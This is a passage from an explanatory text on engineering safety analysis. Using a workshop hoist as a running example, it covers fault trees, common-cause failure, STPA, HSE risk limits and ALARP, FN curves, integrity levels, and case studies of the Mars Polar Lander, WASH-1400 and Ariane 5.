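*Fault tree analysis* works in the opposite direction to FMEA. The analyst starts with one accident, the *top event*, and asks what could cause it, then what could cause each of those causes, stopping at events that have data or need no further breakdown. According to Rausand (2005), Bell Telephone Laboratories first used the technique in 1962 to analyse the Minuteman missile's launch control system, and Boeing improved it.

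NASA was slow to adopt fault tree analysis. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) recounts that an early calculation gave an unacceptably low probability of mission success, which discouraged the agency from calculating such risks. It relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods until after the Challenger accident in 1986. The nuclear industry turned to probabilities after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and the US nuclear regulator published Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues' *Fault Tree Handbook* (1981), which became a standard guide.

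Suppose the hoist's designer, worried about engines still bolted to their vans, adds two overload cut-outs. Each measures the pull on the rod and switches off the motor if the pull is too high. The top event is "the engine falls", and the tree gives four ways for it to happen:

- the rod breaks at a crack under a normal load (C)
- the brake does not hold (B)
- the worker holds the "up" button too long (H) and the limit switch fails (L), so the hook jams against the casing and the chain snaps
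- the motor pulls against something that will not move (O), and both the first cut-out (X) and the second (Y) fail to stop it

The four ways meet at an *OR gate*, which means that any one of them is enough. The events within the third and fourth meet at *AND gates*, which means that all of them must happen. With a plus sign for "or" and a dot for "and", the whole tree is

engine falls = C + B + H·L + O·X·Y

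Each term is a *minimal cut set*. *An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis* defines these as the minimal combinations of basic events that result in the top event. An overload, two failed cut-outs and a failed brake would also drop the engine, but that combination is not minimal because the failed brake is enough by itself. Analysts look at the smallest sets first. If a set has only one member, like the crack or the brake, that single failure causes the accident.

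The algebra is most useful when one event appears in several places. Suppose both cut-outs draw power from the same supply, and neither works without it. Each cut-out now fails if it breaks or if the supply fails (S), so the last term becomes O·(X + S)·(Y + S). Multiplying out gives O·X·Y, O·X·S, O·S·Y and O·S. The two middle terms drop out because O·S already covers them, which leaves O·X·Y + O·S. The cut set O·S shows that a single supply failure disables both cut-outs, even though the drawing shows two devices protecting against an overload.

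A fault tree handles combinations of failures well, but it covers only the accident at the top. A crushed hand needs its own tree. This tree also leaves out the swapped supply wires, unless the analyst thinks of them while asking why the hook might jam against the casing.

### When two safeguards fail together

Fault trees also produce numbers. Suppose a worker tries to lift something immovable once in ten years, so that overloads occur 0.1 times a year, and each cut-out fails on 1 demand in 100. If the cut-outs fail independently, both fail on 1 demand in 10,000. The motor then overloads the rod

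0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 times a year,

or once in 100,000 years.

The two cut-outs are probably the same model, though, and the same technician probably set both of them on the same afternoon. A *common-cause failure* is the failure of several supposedly independent parts from one cause, such as a design flaw, damp or a wrong setting. The simplest way to allow for it is to assume that a fixed share of each part's failures comes from causes that disable all the parts at once. If that share is a tenth, each cut-out's failure probability of 0.01 splits into 0.001 for shared causes and 0.009 for its own. Both cut-outs fail if the shared cause occurs or if each fails by itself:

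0.1 × (0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009) ≈ 0.00011 times a year

This is about 1.1 in 10,000, or eleven times worse. Nearly all of it comes from the shared cause, so making the cut-outs more reliable or adding a third would hardly help.

| Protection | Overloads that reach the rod, per million hoist-years |
|---|---|
| One cut-out | 1,000 |
| Two, fully independent | 10 |
| Two, a tenth of failures shared | 108 |
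| Three, a tenth of failures shared | 100 |
| Two, a hundredth of failures shared | 20 |

The designer gains most by making the cut-outs different. One could weigh the load and the other could measure the motor's current, with separate power supplies and different people to set them. The shared fraction is hard to measure because double failures are rare, and engineers seldom have enough of them to count. They often estimate it from a checklist such as the one in IEC 61508. The estimate matters a great deal when somebody uses the result to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

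### Starting from the commands: STPA

*System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) is the newest of the four methods. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue that older methods analyse each part of a system separately and combine the results. This works if each part behaves the same alone as it does in the system, and if the parts affect one another only in direct and known ways. Leveson and Thomas consider these assumptions close enough to true for the electromechanical machines of the past, but not for systems full of software, where an accident can result from interactions between parts that have all met their requirements.

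One of their examples concerns the car ferries of Washington State. A local hire company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When the ferries moved, the devices disabled the hire cars on board, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived. Another example is a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. It touched down so softly in a crosswind that the switches that sense weight on the wheels did not activate, so the system would not deploy the thrust reversers that slow the aircraft. The pilots expected the reversers to deploy and increased engine power to stop sooner. This pushed the aircraft forwards, and it ended up against a highway embankment.

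STPA treats safety as a matter of control and has four steps.

1. **Define the purpose.** The analyst lists the losses to prevent, such as an injured worker, and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard in STPA is a state of the system, such as "a load is moving above somebody", which is closer to what Guide 51 calls a hazardous situation.
2. **Model the control structure.** This is a diagram of who or what gives commands to what, and what information comes back. The workshop's manager sets rules for the worker, the worker presses buttons, and the controller operates the motor and the brake. Information returns through the limit switch, the cut-outs and the worker's eyes.
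3. **Identify unsafe control actions.** For each command, the analyst asks whether it would be dangerous to leave it out, to give it in the wrong circumstances, to give it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or keep it up too long.
4. **Identify loss scenarios.** The analyst asks how each unsafe action could come about, and why a safe command might not be carried out.

In the third step, the analyst finds that the hoist's "release the brake" command drops the load if the controller gives it before the motor is pulling. The analyst therefore requires that the controller not release the brake until the motor carries the load. In the fourth step, the analyst asks how the controller could violate this requirement. It might treat current in the motor as a sign that the motor is pulling. A three-phase motor with one wire disconnected draws current but does not start, so the controller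 would release the brake and the load would drop. In STPA, the controller's information about the state of the hoist is called its *process model*, and many of the scenarios that analysts find are ways for this model to become wrong.

The same questions apply to people. The worker might press "up" while a colleague is leaning over the engine, because the control hangs where the worker cannot see the hook. FMEA examines a system part by part, so it does not naturally cover a worker's line of sight.

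STPA produces requirements and scenarios but no probabilities. Leveson and Thomas object to putting probabilities on software and human behaviour, because neither fails at random the way a steel rod does. But a designer who can make only one of two improvements may want to know which prevents more accidents, and STPA does not provide that information. Its fourth step also leaves a lot to the analyst's judgment. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal procedure, partly to help new practitioners who get stuck and partly to give reviewers a way to find gaps. Engineers have started to apply STPA to AI systems.

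### The Mars Polar Lander

Leveson and Thomas also cite the Mars Polar Lander as a loss in which no component failed. The NASA spacecraft stopped transmitting as planned before it entered the Martian atmosphere on 3 December 1999, and nobody received another signal from it. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission, appointed a review board, whose *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) is the fullest account.

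The lander was to descend on a parachute, then on rocket engines. It had to switch the engines off within 50 milliseconds of touching the ground so that they would not tip it over. A magnetic sensor in each of its three legs detected the ground. The software read every sensor 100 times a second and treated two positive readings in a row as a touchdown.

The legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres, and the jolt produced a false signal in the sensors. In tests the signal typically lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds, and any signal of 20 milliseconds or more was certain to span two readings. The software stored this as a touchdown. At 40 metres it began to act on the touchdown data, after rejecting any sensor that was giving a positive reading at that moment. The sensors passed this check because the jolt was long over, but the stored touchdown remained, so the software would have cut the engines.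 The lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second instead of 2.4.

JPL calls this the most probable cause and has little doubt about it, but no flight data confirm it because the project had saved money by not transmitting data during the descent.

Whether the software counts as a failed part depends on which requirements it is compared with. The requirements for the whole spacecraft barred the software from using the sensor data until shortly before landing, but engineers omitted that sentence when they wrote the separate software requirements. The software met its own requirements, which supports Leveson and Thomas. But it had an ordinary defect when measured against the spacecraft's requirements, and the team working on the next lander corrected it by adding one line that cleared the stored result.

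Leveson and Thomas also write that the software engineers decided to start reading the sensors early to even out the load on the processor. JPL found the instruction to do this in the requirements for the whole spacecraft. Engineers had included it as a precaution because sudden changes in the processor's workload had caused trouble on other missions, but it helped to create a different problem.

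The loss of Mars Polar Lander is weaker evidence that older methods cannot find such accidents, because a fault tree drawn before the landing included a premature signal from the touchdown sensors. JPL had assembled more than 50 senior experts to draw the tree after NASA lost another Mars spacecraft in September 1999, and they completed their final report two days before the landing. They had no concerns about the software after Lockheed Martin, which had built the lander, described its design and testing to them.

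A test of the whole lander had also missed the fault. SpaceNews' *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team*, from a separate investigation, reports that the sensors were wired incorrectly during that test and that nobody repeated it after correcting the wiring. According to Spaceflight Now, the sensors tripped in four of five later tests on a similar lander.

*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) applies STPA to the accident. The unsafe control action is a command to disable the engines while the spacecraft is still in the air. The command is given because vibration in the legs produces misleading feedback, which leads the process model to wrongly place the spacecraft on the ground. Thomas already knew the cause, so the analysis shows that STPA can describe the accident, but not whether a team using it in 1998 would have asked about leg vibration or accepted the same reassurance from Lockheed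 Martin.

### Comparing STPA with the older methods

Leveson and Thomas write that in every evaluation of their method, STPA, against fault trees, HAZOP and similar techniques, STPA found all the scenarios that the older methods found and many more, often involving software or no failure at all. They add that in some cases analysts studied a system without knowing that it had already had an accident, and only those using STPA found the cause. They also say that STPA took much less time and money. But they developed the method, and for details they refer readers to presentations at their workshops.

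Such comparisons are also hard to make fairly. The result depends heavily on who does each analysis, and counting scenarios gives a trivial one the same weight as a fatal one.

Defenders of the older methods reply that a good analyst can use them to find interactions too. The swapped supply wires on the hoist are an interaction between parts that have not failed, and the HAZOP team finds them with an ordinary guide word. In a real case, investigators of the Mars Polar Lander's loss drew another fault tree, which led them to examine the software meant to switch the lander to its backup radio receiver. They found that the software could never have made the switch if the main receiver had failed during the descent. Design reviews, code reviews and tests had all missed this.

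The older methods can do what this reply says, but only if the analyst thinks of the interaction. STPA requires the analyst to ask about every command, which may explain the extra software problems its developers report. For a hoist with a simple controller, the difference is probably small, and an engineer with a week might do better with FMEA and a HAZOP. The case for STPA gets stronger as the software makes more of the decisions.

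### Why nobody can prove the list complete

An analyst can show that a hazard analysis covers everything in its model of the system. The FMEA worksheet has a line for every part on the drawing, and the HAZOP team has applied every guide word to every function. But the list of hazards is complete only relative to that model, whether it is a drawing, a description of the functions, a chosen accident or a control diagram. The analysis can miss hazards that come from outside the model, such as an electrician rewiring the workshop six years after a hoist's drawings were made.

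Better models help, but they don't solve the problem, because there is no list of everything that could matter to check a model against. The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge could have applied any of these methods flawlessly and still missed flutter if they had modeled wind as a steady sideways push.

Engineers can partly check whether a list of hazards is complete by using a method biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake, which involves catching some of them twice. Suppose two teams analyse the hoist separately. One finds 40 hazards, the other finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The second team found 24 of the first team's 40, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the hazards, the total is 30 / 0.6, or 50. Together the teams have found 46, so about four are missing.

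The estimate is probably too low, because it assumes that the teams work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. In practice, both teams find the obvious hazards, so their findings overlap heavily and look more complete than they are. Both also miss hazards that their shared training didn't cover. Like the cut-outs, two analyses by similar people have common causes of failure.

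### What engineers do instead

Since no method can guarantee a complete list of hazards, engineers combine several that miss different ones. JPL found that the Mars Polar Lander project had carried out an extended form of FMEA before launch but no formal fault tree of the whole system. It calls the two methods complementary. Analysts build a fault tree by working down from the accident, which gives them an overview they can lose in the details when they work up from the parts, as in FMEA. On the hoist, engineers find the stuck limit switch with FMEA, the swapped wires with HAZOP, and the brake that releases too early with STPA, while the fault tree shows them that the failure of a single power supply disables both cut-outs.

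Engineers also study accidents and near misses, which reveal hazards that nobody had thought of. This only works if the system leaves a record. The Mars Polar Lander was designed to send no data during its descent, and it was lost. JPL's review board thought that this design decision was reasonable for a project with so little money, but unjustifiable for the Mars programme as a whole, because the designers of the next lander could not learn from the loss.

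Engineers record each hazard in a *hazard log*, along with its causes, the measures against it, the evidence that those measures work and the person responsible. The log stays open as long as the system is in use. The entry for the swapped wires might require a relay that stops the motor from starting if the supply is connected the wrong way round. That entry should stay open until somebody has swapped the wires on purpose and watched the relay work. The workshop should repeat the test whenever an electrician changes the supply.

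The last safeguard is review by people who did not design the system and do not report to those who did. They can question assumptions that the designers no longer notice, but they need the time and authority to check the answers they get. JPL's review board found that reviewers of the Mars Polar Lander had raised most of the right technical concerns, but the project had usually closed them based on Lockheed Martin's answers, without independent technical support. The board recommended that the project send each answer back to whoever had raised the concern, who could judge whether it dealt with the problem.

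## Risk models and how much risk is accepted

The designer of the workshop hoist now has a log of hazards and a limited budget. To decide which hazards to spend it on, and when to stop, the designer needs to estimate how often each accident would happen and how many people it would hurt. Engineers get these estimates from a *risk model*, which links the events that can start an accident, the protections that might stop it, and the harm that follows if they fail.

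### From an overload to a death

Most risk models contain *event trees*. A fault tree works backwards from an accident to its causes, whereas an event tree works forwards from one *initiating event*. The analyst lists the protections in the order they should act and splits the tree at each one into success and failure branches. Every path through the tree leads to an outcome, and the path's frequency is the frequency of the initiating event multiplied by the probabilities of the branches along the path.

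Suppose the initiating event for the hoist is a worker trying to lift an engine still bolted to its van, and that this happens 0.1 times a year. Two overload cut-outs should stop the motor. If both fail, assume the rod breaks and the hoist falls. Somebody is standing beneath it 1 time in 10, and half of the people it hits die.

| First cut-out | Second cut-out | Somebody beneath | Outcome | Times per million years |
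|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | – | Motor stops | 99,000 |
| Fails | Works | – | Motor stops | 892 |
| Fails | Fails | No | Hoist falls on the floor | 97 |
| Fails | Fails | Yes | Worker survives | 5.4 |
| Fails | Fails | Yes | Worker dies | 5.4 |

The hoist falls about 1.1 times in 10,000 years and kills about 5 people per million years of operation. If 100,000 workshops each used such a hoist for ten years, about five workers would die this way.

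The probability at each branch depends on what has already happened. Because the two cut-outs share some causes of failure, the second fails about 1 time in 9 when the first has failed, not 1 time in 100.

This tree covers one initiating event. A complete model of the hoist also needs trees for the other initiating events, such as the cracked rod and the slipping brake, and adds up the results. For a nuclear power station, analysts draw many event trees and use fault trees to estimate the probabilities at the branches.

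### The limits HSE publishes

Whether 5 in a million is low enough depends on what people will accept. The main British guide to that is HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). HSE regards a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as unacceptable for nearly all workers. For members of the public who bear a risk because society benefits from it, the limit is 1 in 10,000. Below 1 in a million, HSE calls the risk "broadly acceptable" for both groups. Between these levels, a risk is tolerable if those responsible have assessed it properly, keep it as low as reasonably practicable and review it periodically.

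These limits apply to one person, whereas the event tree gives deaths per hoist. If the same worker is always underneath, that worker's yearly risk is about 5 in a million, nearly 200 times below the limit and five times above the broadly acceptable level. If five colleagues take turns, each has a yearly risk of about 1 in a million, although the expected number of deaths stays the same. The limits also cover all of a person's risks at work, so the designer cannot allot the whole limit to one hoist.

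HSE says its upper limits "rarely bite" because it set them for the activities that are hardest to control, and most industries are well below them. In 1999/2000, about 1 in 21,000 construction workers died at work, as did about 1 in 13,000 workers in farming, forestry and fishing (not counting sea fishing). The level of risk also doesn't settle every question. In the late 1990s, about 1 in 1.5 million people in Britain died from gas each year, which is below the broadly acceptable level. HSE still took enforcement action because some landlords were putting their tenants at risk by skipping cheap safety checks.

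The framework is a compromise between three ways of deciding how safe is safe enough. Regulators can cap the risk to any individual, weigh the costs of a precaution against its benefits, or require the best available technology. HSE sees a problem with using any of these alone. A cap can force decisions based on unrealistic worst cases. Weighing costs against benefits sets no upper limit on the risk to any individual. Requiring the best technology everywhere would mean furniture workshops had to be as clean as medicine factories.

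### Is another cut-out worth its cost?

Even when a risk is within the limit, British law requires employers to reduce it to *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP). The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which oversees nuclear sites, explains in *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* that this duty applies whatever the size of the risk. A company can therefore break the law by neglecting a cheap way to reduce a risk, even one that is broadly acceptable.

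The test comes from *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. Under the Court of Appeal's definition, which appears in HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, the risk is weighed against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. The owner may leave the risk alone only if the money, time or trouble would be in "gross disproportion" to the risk. If it would only somewhat outweigh the risk, the owner must still act.

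Suppose the hoist's designer can add a third cut-out for £400. It could be the same model as the other two, or a different type with its own power supply that shares no causes of failure with them. The hoist will last 20 years, and the designer values preventing one death at £2 million, a little above the £1.83 million that British government guidelines used in 2016.

| | Same model | Different type |
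|---|---|---|
| Deaths per million years with the third cut-out | 5.0 | 0.05 |
| Deaths prevented in 20 years | 0.000008 | 0.0001 |
| Value of preventing them | £16 | £210 |
| Cost divided by benefit | 25 | about 2 |

No legal rule sets how large this ratio must be before the disproportion counts as gross. ONR cites figures that John Locke, a former head of HSE, suggested at a public inquiry. He proposed up to 3 for risks to workers and between about 2 and 10 for risks to the public, depending on the level of risk. By that standard, the designer need not fit a third cut-out of the same model but must fit the different type. Including injuries and smashed engines would slightly strengthen the case for fitting it.

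The result depends heavily on the inputs. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* warns that some of them may be uncertain by a factor of three or more, so a company that narrowly exceeds the accepted ratio has not made a compelling case for doing nothing. The official value of a life goes back to an opinion survey of 167 people, and critics have argued for £16 million to £22 million. At £20 million, the ratio for the third cut-out of the same model falls from 25 to 2.5, and the designer would have to fit it too if nothing better were available.

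Both regulators limit the use of such calculations. HSE does not let a company use them to justify an intolerable risk, or to avoid established good practice unless the alternative is at least as effective. ONR ignores whether the company can afford the measure. It treats the test mainly as a reasoned argument about what more the company could do and why it should not do it.

The word "gross" has become controversial. When the UK's highest court considered the test in 2011, Lord Mance called it an "unjustified gloss" on the wording of the law in his lead judgment, according to SHP, a trade magazine for safety professionals. The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), by the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce under the economist John Fingleton, attributes disproportionate decisions to an overly conservative culture and recommends that the government, not individual regulators, define how much risk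 is tolerable. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, expects the review's effects on safety law to reach well beyond the nuclear industry.

In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK Government promises to define in law what "grossly disproportionate" means for nuclear employers. Its example of excess caution is a target of 0.02 millisieverts a year for the radiation dose a member of the public receives from a nuclear site, compared with the 2.6 millisieverts a year that the average person in Britain receives from all sources. Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex reply in Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026) that the reforms rest on assumption instead of evidence and downplay safety risks. ONR is revising the principles its inspectors use to judge nuclear sites, and the Nuclear Industry Association (2026) expects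 the final version in December 2026.

### Why regulators judge disasters separately

Two hypothetical factories each have a thousand neighbours. One has small accidents that kill one neighbour every thousand years on average. The other has no small accidents, but once every million years on average it explodes and kills all thousand. Each neighbour of either factory has a 1 in a million chance of being killed by it each year, and both factories cause the same average number of deaths per year. But the explosion would wipe out a community, and people would ask why anyone had allowed the factory to be there.

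*Societal risk* is the relationship between how often accidents happen and how many people they affect. Engineers show it with an *FN curve*, which plots the frequency F of accidents that kill N *or more* people against N, usually on logarithmic scales. The curve never rises as N increases, because every accident that kills at least 100 people also kills at least 10. A regulator can draw a limit on the same graph and see whether the curve crosses it.

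HSE proposes one point for such a limit. It would treat the risk from a major industrial site as intolerable if accidents that kill 50 or more people are likely to happen there more than once in 5,000 years. HSE based this on the fuel and chemical installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk to be just tolerable after improvements. HSE says the criterion may not suit other kinds of disaster, such as burst dams or crushes in sports stadiums.

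Extending a limit from one size of accident to others requires an assumption about how much rarer deadlier accidents must be. In *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, which covered sites with large quantities of dangerous chemicals, HSE assumed that accidents ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare. This sets the limit at once in 1,000 years for 10 or more deaths and once in 50,000 years for 500 or more. The Netherlands has used a rule that accidents ten times as deadly must be a hundred times as rare, which expresses a special aversion to large disasters. In its guidance, HSE came to prefer the average number of deaths as its measure, because research had questioned whether the mathematics should include such an aversion.

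Britain also limits societal risk by restricting where nuclear power stations can be built. According to Stephenson Harwood's *Too Close To Home* (2026), planners divide the land around a proposed reactor into rings and slices out to 30 km and give more weight to people who live closer. The site fails if the weighted population exceeds the equivalent of 1,000 people per square kilometre across the whole circle, or 5,000 in any one slice. A new housing estate can therefore make a site unacceptable without changing the risk to anyone who already lived there.

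### Turning accepted risk into a requirement

An engineer designing a cut-out needs a reliability requirement that reflects how many deaths society will tolerate. The standard IEC 61508 links the two through the *safety integrity level*, a grade from 1 to 4 that sets how reliable a safety function must be and how rigorously engineers must develop it.

Without any cut-outs, the hoist would come down once in 10 years on average and kill somebody once in 200 years, which is well above HSE's limit for workers. Suppose the designer accepts a risk of death from this hazard of 1 in 100,000 a year. The cut-outs must make deaths 500 times rarer, so they may all fail together on no more than 1 overload in 500.

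| Integrity level | Works on demand: probability of failing when needed | Works continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

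A limit of 1 failure in 500 overloads falls in level 2, and the two cut-outs meet it because they fail together on about 1 overload in 900. If the designer accepts a risk of only 1 in a million a year, the limit becomes 1 failure in 5,000 overloads, which is in level 3 and too strict for this pair.

The arithmetic covers parts that wear out or break at random. Programming mistakes do not occur at random, so the standard also prescribes methods of design, review and testing that become stricter at each level. A cut-out does not qualify for level 3 unless its software was developed using the methods for that level, however low its calculated failure rate. This is a sensible precaution, but there is little evidence that the methods for level 3 make software ten times more reliable than those for level 2.

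Carmakers use a related standard, ISO 26262, in which the levels run from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers imagine a fault in a driving situation and rate three things. *Severity* is how badly it could injure people, from 1 to 3. *Exposure* is how often cars are in that situation, from 1 to 4. *Controllability* is how hard it would be for the driver or others to avoid the harm, from 1 to 3. Ratings that total 10 give level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management.

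For example, steering that turns by itself at motorway speed gets level D, because it could kill (severity 3), cars often travel at that speed (exposure 4), and few drivers could correct it (controllability 3). Both headlights going out on a dark road might rate 3 for severity, 3 for exposure and, because most drivers could brake safely, 2 for controllability, which gives level B. The engineers do not rate how likely the fault is, because the level determines how unlikely they must make it.

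Aviation regulators in the US and Europe set a maximum probability for each type of failure. A catastrophic failure, which usually means losing the aircraft and many of the people in it, must have an average probability below 1 in a billion per flight hour. Regulators derived this limit from past accident rates. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. To ensure that new aircraft did no worse, regulators assumed that an aircraft might have 100 different potentially catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them.

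The 100 was an arbitrary round number. If an aircraft had 1,000 such failures, each just meeting the target, its systems alone would cause as many accidents as all causes together did in the past. No one can run a test for a billion hours either, since that is about 114,000 years. Regulators therefore also require that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely it is.

### The Reactor Safety Study

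The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first full risk model of a nuclear power station, the *Reactor Safety Study* (better known as WASH-1400), in October 1975. A team led by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied two American reactors. They used event trees to trace what might follow a burst pipe or a power cut, and fault trees to estimate how often the pumps and valves would fail.

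The Reactor Safety Study estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation, and that most meltdowns would kill few people or nobody in the short term. It found that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed more to the risk than the sudden break of a large pipe, which regulators had concentrated on. Its public summary used FN curves, which plot how often accidents kill at least a given number of people, and on these 100 reactors looked about as dangerous as meteorites.

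In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis reported to the Commission on these estimates. The group approved of the method and wanted regulators to use it more. But it could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, and it believed Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty. It criticised the study's thin data, weak statistics and treatment of shared causes of failure. It also found the study's report hard to check and the summary misleading. In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer regarded the study's overall estimate of risk as reliable.

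Two months later, a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, and the operators, misled by their instruments, turned down the emergency cooling. The accident was a small leak made worse by human error, a kind that Rasmussen's team had considered important. It revived interest in the study that the Commission had just disowned.

The world's nuclear power stations have run for about 20,000 reactor-years. The estimate of one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years implies about one accident in that time. There have been three major ones, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, which destroyed five reactor cores in total. If the estimate were right and accidents were independent, the chance of three or more would be about 8%. So the estimate looks optimistic, but the record doesn't rule it out.

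The comparison is also not entirely fair, because Rasmussen's team studied two American designs and Chernobyl's reactor was very different. The US alone has had one meltdown in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. If the estimate were right, the chance of at least one in that time would be about 22%. But operators have made many improvements since 1975, partly because of such studies, so even a perfect estimate for the reactors of that time should overstate the risk now. Half a century of operation can show that the estimate was not wrong by a factor of a hundred, but not much more than that.

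### Objections to risk models

Lewis's complaint about uncertainty also applies to the hoist. The figure of 5.4 deaths per million years is less precise than it looks, because it is roughly the product of five inputs, most of them guesses: how often workers overload the hoist, how often a cut-out fails, what share of failures have a common cause, how often somebody is underneath, and how often that person dies. If each input could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and the errors are independent, the result could easily be wrong by a factor of 12. The true figure might be anywhere from about 0.5 to 60.

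Defenders of risk models reply that some conclusions still hold. Even 60 deaths per million years is far below HSE's limit of 1,000 for a worker, so the designer can be fairly confident that the hoist's risk is not intolerable, though it may not be broadly acceptable. Shared causes also account for most of the double failures in the model over a wide range of inputs. This is a good defence as long as the analyst publishes the range, because people given a single figure may treat 5.4 as better than 5.8.

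A risk model is harder to defend when it leaves out possible causes of an accident. In March 1975, a worker looking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama accidentally set fire to the foam around some cables. The fire burned about 1,600 cables and disabled much of the emergency cooling for one reactor. Rasmussen's team was finishing its work at the time and had to add an analysis of the fire. At Fukushima, a tsunami flooded the emergency generators of several reactors at once, so a model that treated each reactor separately would have missed much of the danger.

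Omissions nearly always make a system look safer than it is, because the calculated risk excludes accidents that nobody has thought of. Analysts can reply that intuition omits causes too, and that a written model at least lets other people look for the gaps. But this does not justify treating the calculated risk as the real one. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the model lacks an important cause, a calculated probability of 1 in 100 million may depend more on which causes the analyst thought of than on the plant's actual risk.

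Many companies avoid detailed calculation by using a *risk matrix*, a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of severity along the other, where the colour of each cell shows a hazard's priority. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed mathematically that such grids can rank hazards in the wrong order. Suppose a workshop's matrix calls an accident "likely" if it happens more than once in 100 years and "severe" if it costs more than £100,000. A hazard that costs £110,000 once in 90 years is likely and severe, so it is rated red, the highest priority. One that costs £5 million once in 110 years is severe but unlikely, so it is rated amber, a lower priority. Yet the amber hazard costs about £45,000 a year on average, and the red one about £1,200.

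Cox found that mistakes are worst when frequent accidents tend to be mild and rare ones serious, which is the usual pattern. A matrix can then do worse than choosing at random. Its users answer that it is quick, gets a team talking, and separates trivial hazards from terrible ones well enough. Those are reasonable grounds for using it to do a first sort of the hoist's hazard log, but they don't justify using the colours to decide between two expensive improvements.

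All these methods also have trouble with very large accidents, because multiplying harm by a very low probability can make a disaster seem minor. In a worked example, HSE considers a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. The explosion is expected once in 100,000 years, and the plant will run for 25 years. Eliminating the risk is valued at £9,283, so even with a disproportion factor of 10, the company would have to spend only about £93,000. Some people find that figure absurdly low, while others think it is correct because money spent elsewhere would save more lives.

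The difficulty is greater if there is no limit to how bad an accident can be. The average number of deaths a year is the sum of the frequencies on the FN curve for one or more deaths, two or more, three or more and so on. On the line through HSE's point, these frequencies are 1 in 100 a year, 1 in 200, 1 in 300 and so on. They add up to about 0.045 deaths a year if no accident can kill more than 50 people, and about 0.09 if the worst can kill 5,000. Each further tenfold increase in the worst accident adds another 0.023, so the sum grows without limit. If the curve falls more slowly than this, the rarest accidents, which engineers know least about, account for almost all of the average.

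For a hoist or a chemical plant, the number of people nearby limits how many an accident can harm, and engineers can lower that limit by storing less of the chemical or building further from a town. Such a limit is much harder to set for a pandemic or, some researchers believe, for advanced AI. HSE considers more than averages, and accepts that society may regard some consequences as too extreme to risk, however small the probability. But almost any activity could lead to catastrophe through some far-fetched chain of events, so a regulator applying that principle must still judge which chains are credible.

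## Verification, validation and what testing can prove

The hoist's designer requires that the two overload cut-outs fail together on no more than 1 overload in 500. Engineers still have to verify that the hoist meets this requirement and validate it in a real workshop, and the two checks catch different mistakes.

If a specification says a cut-out must trip at 1,250 kg and it trips at 1,500 kg, a technician with a set of weights will find the fault, because the specification states the correct load. But a cut-out might trip at exactly 1,250 kg and also whenever a worker takes up the chain too fast, so that after a month the workers bypass it with a piece of wire. However often the technician repeats the test, it won't reveal the wire, so somebody has to go to the workshop and look.

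### Ariane 5: software that suited another rocket

The first Ariane 5, a European rocket, broke up on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. It carried two inertial reference systems, which measured its motion and orientation, with one on standby in case the other failed. Both ran the same software, almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

Part of that software aligned the unit's sensors before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. If a countdown stopped in its last seconds, this let engineers restart it without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. They used this feature once, in 1989, according to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996). Ariane 5 prepared for launch differently and did not need it. Engineers kept it anyway, presumably because they did not want to change software that worked.

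The alignment routine converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a format with a much lower maximum. The designers identified seven variables for which such a conversion could fail, but protected only four because they wanted to keep the processor's workload below 80%. They left the horizontal variable unprotected because they reasoned that it would stay far from its limit. It did on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast.

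About 37 seconds into the sequence, the conversion failed and the standby unit shut down. The active unit failed in the same way a twentieth of a second later and sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the rocket turned so sharply that aerodynamic forces broke it apart.

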